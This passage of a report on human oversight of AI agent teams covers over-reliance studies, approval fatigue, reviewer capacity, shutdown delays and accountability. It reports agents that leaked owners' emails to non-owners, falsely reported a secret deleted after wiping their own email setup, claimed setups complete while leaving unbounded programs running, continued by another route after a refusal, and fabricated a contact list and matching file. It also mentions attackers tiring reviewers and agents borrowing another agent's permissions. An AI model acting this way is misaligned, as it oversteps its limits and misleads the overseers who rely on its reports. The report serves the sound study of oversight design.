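People can check a model's sources, and physicians' ratings of CORA's sources were a good guide to its accuracy. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians rating its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 66% of the rest. But wrong answers were also more persuasive when the sources seemed to support them.

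| Physician's behaviour | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

The last row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged for themselves whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the answers without sources, so the study does not show that sources increase over-reliance overall. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which answers with sources were associated with less over-reliance. Sources probably help most when people can quickly check whether a passage supports the claim.

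Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that interrupt automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog*, such methods reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that some studies found more over-reliance with cognitive forcing.

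All the physicians in the CORA study answered before seeing CORA's answer, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. They might have given up more if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study did not test this. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which the model gave either the first or the second opinion. Both orders improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the model alone.

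### Guidelines for mixed teams

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna et al., 2026), a paper for the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, offers 24 guidelines for designing teams of people and LLM agents. The researchers held a workshop with 15 experts, then collected 481 design recommendations from 93 empirical papers and condensed the results of both steps into 27 guidelines. Ten more experts applied these to imagined failures of a coding, legal, travel or health assistant. The researchers then merged overlapping guidelines and reworded others.

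The guidelines address the agent, the person who works with it, the team's designer and the organisation. The table lists some of their recommendations, along with some from the workshop experts.

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Roles | Base the team on the organisation's needs, make its structure adjustable and break down tasks together |
| Capabilities | Tell teammates what one can and cannot do |
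| Clarification | Have the agent ask when it is unsure, for example whether a dish is gluten-free |
| Authority | Keep the person in overall control, hand over control explicitly and correct agents that stray from the team's goals |
| Limits | Do not let the agent make payments or change files on its own |

The last three rows draw partly on the workshop, where experts accepted that the agent may temporarily take control. A blanket ban on changing files would rule out most coding agents, so teams would have to adapt the ban to the task.

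The experts who tested the guidelines worried that step-by-step explanations could lead to over-reliance. Yurrita and colleagues therefore changed "Provide explanations for output verification" to "Provide information for output verification", which fits the mixed results on explanations. The test measured whether experts found the guidelines clear, relevant and useful for thinking of remedies, but not whether teams that follow them make better decisions.

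### Teammate or tool

The dispute over what to call these systems is partly about how people should treat them. Shneiderman preferred "supertool" to "teammate" partly because it makes clear that the person is in charge. The National Academies committee replied that a soldier may depend on a map or a helmet, but neither adapts to what the soldier does. An AI system can have its own part in a joint task, so others have to coordinate with it. The committee also pointed out that search teams already include dogs, which nobody expects to work like people.

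*Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who see AI only as a tool make too little use of it. The physicians who overlooked GPT-5.4's suggestions are consistent with this, though nobody tested whether a different label for the AI would have changed their behaviour. Lou and colleagues also concede that an AI system cannot take full responsibility for a decision, which is a strong reason not to treat it as a colleague in every respect.

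The advertising experiment gives some support to both the tool and teammate views. The agents wrote about 58% of the text, a larger share than the word "tool" usually implies. But people got better results when they instructed the agent than when they tried to build rapport with it, so habits that help in human teams may not help with agents. Specifying what the system may do, when it must ask and who is responsible for the result is more useful to designers than deciding whether to call it a tool or a teammate.

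The word "team" may also suit some uses better than others. The experts who tested the guidelines found them relevant to coding and law, where people work with an agent repeatedly. They had more doubts about a travel assistant that serves a customer once, and one asked, "Who is the team here?"

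## Human oversight of agent teams

A person working with one model can read all its answers, but nobody can read everything that fifty agents write and do. A team's supervisor therefore has to choose which actions to review and when, and this choice largely determines which mistakes people can still catch.

### Before, during or after the action

A supervisor can approve each action in advance, watch the team and step in when necessary, or review the work afterwards.

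| Form of oversight | What the supervisor sees | Time available | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One proposed action, often a technical command | As long as the agent can wait, while other requests queue up | Approval becomes a habit |
| Supervising with power to intervene | A live view or summary of the team's work | Until the action takes effect, sometimes only seconds | Attention wanders, and the supervisor takes over without understanding the situation |
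| Reviewing afterwards | Results, reports and traces | Hours or days | The harm has already happened, or the record is incomplete or wrong |

Suppose 50 agents each send one approval request every ten minutes. That makes 300 requests an hour, so a reviewer who does nothing else has 12 seconds for each. If a proper check takes a minute, one reviewer can handle only ten agents. The organisation then needs five reviewers, or it must cut requests by four fifths.

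Extra time doesn't help if the request for approval contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and finds that weak user review contributed to the problems in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains.

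### How often people approve

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to judge, so asking people to approve plans may make better use of their attention.

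Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer in the example with 50 agents would reach the fiftieth prompt after ten minutes. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

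The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding their judgement to it would have achieved little. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no files of their own at stake. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment.

People did much better in a smaller study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on automated review. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

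The reported figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of overreaching actions, automated review about 54% and standing rules about 40%. The rules did worst because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

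Yan's participants had only 18 actions to review and had just practised on examples, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task. The actions also differed, so the two catch rates are not directly comparable. Still, both results are consistent with approval working better when requests are few and the reviewer has no other task.

Refusing an agent's request may not stop it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent kept going by another route. The interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent was staying within the limit. The study recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone.

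### The limits of a reviewer's attention

If each request tires the reviewer, sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of reviews so far and C the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%.

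When software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending even fewer raised that share again, because the software let more dangerous actions through without review. An attacker could also tire the reviewer with harmless requests so that a dangerous one is more likely to be approved.

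Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, which supports the curve's general shape. But they missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so a realistic reviewer would start far below 100%.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, an organisation may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded until something goes wrong.

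Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions and leave the rest to people. If the rules handle four fifths of the requests from the 50 agents, the human reviewer has a minute for each of the remaining 60. But a dangerous action that the rules classify as routine never reaches the reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they have little or no control over.

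### Watching and taking over

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to about 9%.

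According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that top users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time. The figures don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments or how many problems they miss.

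Research on older kinds of automation suggests that supervisors may be least prepared for the rare failures that require them to step in. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which more reliable and extensive automation makes its overseers less likely to know what they need to know when they have to take over. Automation also frees people for other tasks, which then take up their attention.

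A more transparent system helps only when the supervisor is looking at it. Sharing the work between person and machine improves the person's awareness, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Regular periods of manual work have worked better, improving people's engagement and helping them keep their skills. Reid and colleagues likewise suggest reserving some decisions for people even when agents could make them.

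A supervisor who notices a problem may still fail to correct it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent lost more than eight hours before a person ended the search. Deleting the file early might have worked better than arguing, since the agents kept finding it.

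### Whose instructions agents follow

Supervisors also need to know who is instructing an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran in a live laboratory environment for two weeks in February 2026, with access to email, a chat service, files and a command line. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also send it messages. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

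The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful, though they refused some, including one for their configuration files. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that were unrelated to that person. Another refused to disclose a sensitive number but later passed on the whole message that contained it. A reviewer who sees only the proposed action can miss these failures, because sending an email file is normal when the owner asks for it.

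Reid and colleagues warn that an agent without permission for an action may ask another agent that has it, and the second agent may assume that a person has authorised the request. They recommend giving each agent narrower permissions than the agent that assigned its work, and checking a person's current authorisation before every sensitive action.

The agents' reports were also unreliable. One agent had agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. It had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the online mailbox. In another test, an agent that had to monitor a file started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete. A supervisor has to inspect the mailbox or the machine itself to find such errors, because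 the agents report success.

People also misjudged the situation. One owner thought two agents were stuck in an endless exchange, panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been prompting the agents to continue every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues looked for individual examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. They gave the agents unrestricted command-line access and did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on, which is not meant for several users. A well-configured system should therefore do better, but many people set up such agents at home, where nobody checks the configuration.

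### One organisation, several or none in charge

An owner can shut down their own agent but not those of other organisations. Reid and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of governance by the rules that bind all the agents involved. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact on the public internet with no central authority.

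In one of their examples, a company's agent negotiates the purchase of server hardware on a marketplace. A manager has mistakenly authorised it to spend $20,000 and corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The table extends this example to the other two levels.

| Who runs the seller's agent | What the company can still do | What it cannot do |
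|---|---|---|
| Another department of the same company | Stop both agents, cancel the order and read all the logs | Recover time already lost |
| A supplier on a marketplace | Stop its own agent and use the marketplace's dispute process or cooling-off period, if there is one | Cancel the sale alone or inspect the supplier's agent |
| An unknown party on the open internet | Stop its own agent and try to contact the seller | Force the seller to identify itself or return the money |

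Checking the limit again just before the purchase would prevent the mistake at all three levels, but the levels differ in what the company can do after a mistake. In a marketplace, remedies such as a cooling-off period work only if the participants agreed to them beforehand. In an open environment, the company depends almost entirely on limits it set for its own agent, such as a cap on total spending or a list of permitted services.

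Checking an unfamiliar agent's reputation is a weak substitute for shared rules, because one agent can register under many names and recommend itself. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers identified only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

An organisation can also move to a less controlled level without noticing. For example, a customer-service agent built for human customers may end up dealing with a customer's agent, though nobody has tested how the two behave together. Reid and colleagues base their framework on published research and talks with companies. They present the parts about environments shaped by agents as possibilities, not forecasts. The framework helps identify who can apply a control, but it doesn't measure how well the controls work.

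### Stopping a team

Overseers need time to notice a problem, decide to stop the team and carry out that decision. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, 50 agents that each act every five seconds could take another 350 actions.

Deciding can take much longer. Under OpenAI's rules, a flagged process stops immediately if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The same 50 agents would take 18,000 actions in half an hour. Stopping by default when nobody can explain an alert is sensible, but neither time limit is short enough to prevent an agent from deleting a database, so such actions need to be blocked in advance.

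Stopping the model also doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. The background programs in the laboratory study would have kept running without further output from the agent, and an orchestrator's workers can continue after the orchestrator has stopped. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that a shutdown order pass down to every agent the orchestrator has started. As a backup, each agent should have a time limit, and the system should cap the number of agents and the resources they use.

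An abrupt stop can cause damage, for example if an agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it. Teams therefore need to practise stopping and restarting before an emergency.

In open environments, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared services. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but the internet has no equivalent mechanism for halting agents across platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other organisations' business to contain such a failure.

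### Who answers for the result

After a failure, investigators need to know what each agent did and on whose authority. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for every running copy of an agent, linked to a named person, because a shared account hides which copy acted. When several companies are involved, each can sign the records of its own agents. The signature commits the company to those records but does not prove that they are accurate.

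When planning and decisions are spread across many agents, it is hard to work out what happened, even with complete records. Reid and colleagues suggest testing this by having reviewers reconstruct finished jobs from the logs, to see how long they take and what they miss. Automated tools can help, but they still often misidentify the step where a failure occurred.

A team of agents can fail even when no single agent made a mistake. Suppose ten agents share a daily allowance of 1,000 paid searches, and each needs 150 for its task. The allowance runs out after two thirds of the work, although every agent used a reasonable number. The fault lies in how someone set up the team. Organisations therefore need to decide in advance which person is accountable for the team. An agent cannot be, because penalties such as dismissal or liability have no effect on it.

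The person named as responsible for oversight also needs enough time and authority to do the job. A reviewer who has 12 seconds per request and no power to stop the team has little chance of preventing a failure, even though they can be blamed for it.

The European Union's AI Act addresses some of these points for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice unusual behaviour, guard against over-reliance, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not limit a reviewer's workload. Its duties depend mainly on what a system is used for, so they do not cover many teams of coding agents.

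The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. Organisations therefore need to check which date applies to their system.

Official guidance on agents is newer and mostly concerns single agents. Reid and colleagues point to a framework that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, and to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In the United States, the standards agency NIST announced an initiative in February 2026 that prioritises agents' identity, authorisation and security. None of these is a law making a particular person answerable when a team of agents fails.

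### The case for autonomy and the case for control

The main argument for giving agents more autonomy is that constant approval takes a lot of time and catches little. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. However, users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks may explain part of both results.

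People are also too slow to make some decisions. The National Academies mention a system in American fighter aircraft that takes control when the plane is about to crash into the ground. It has saved several lives, although it may also make pilots complacent.

Strict limits can also keep useful systems out of service. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never leave the experimental stage because risk assessors cannot list everything a general-purpose agent might do. One possible solution is to treat an agent like an apprentice and give it more freedom as evidence of good work accumulates. But a new version of the underlying model may behave differently from the one that produced that evidence.

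The argument for tighter control is that automated review still misses some dangerous requests. Suppose 1% of the 300 hourly requests are dangerous. A reviewer that catches 89% of them lets one through about every three hours. That may be acceptable if the damage can be undone by restoring a file from a backup, but not if the team can transfer large sums of money. Anthropic itself still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

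Reid and colleagues add a longer-term concern that handing many decisions over to agents can leave people with little influence over the systems they depend on, even though each handover may look reasonable and well controlled. Companies have little commercial reason to prevent this if teams without human approval are faster and cheaper.

Much of this conflict disappears when people review only the actions that are hard to undo. If the 50 agents together propose ten such actions an hour and automated checks handle all other actions, one reviewer has six minutes for each. That is enough time to open the file, check who asked for the change and call them if anything is unclear.
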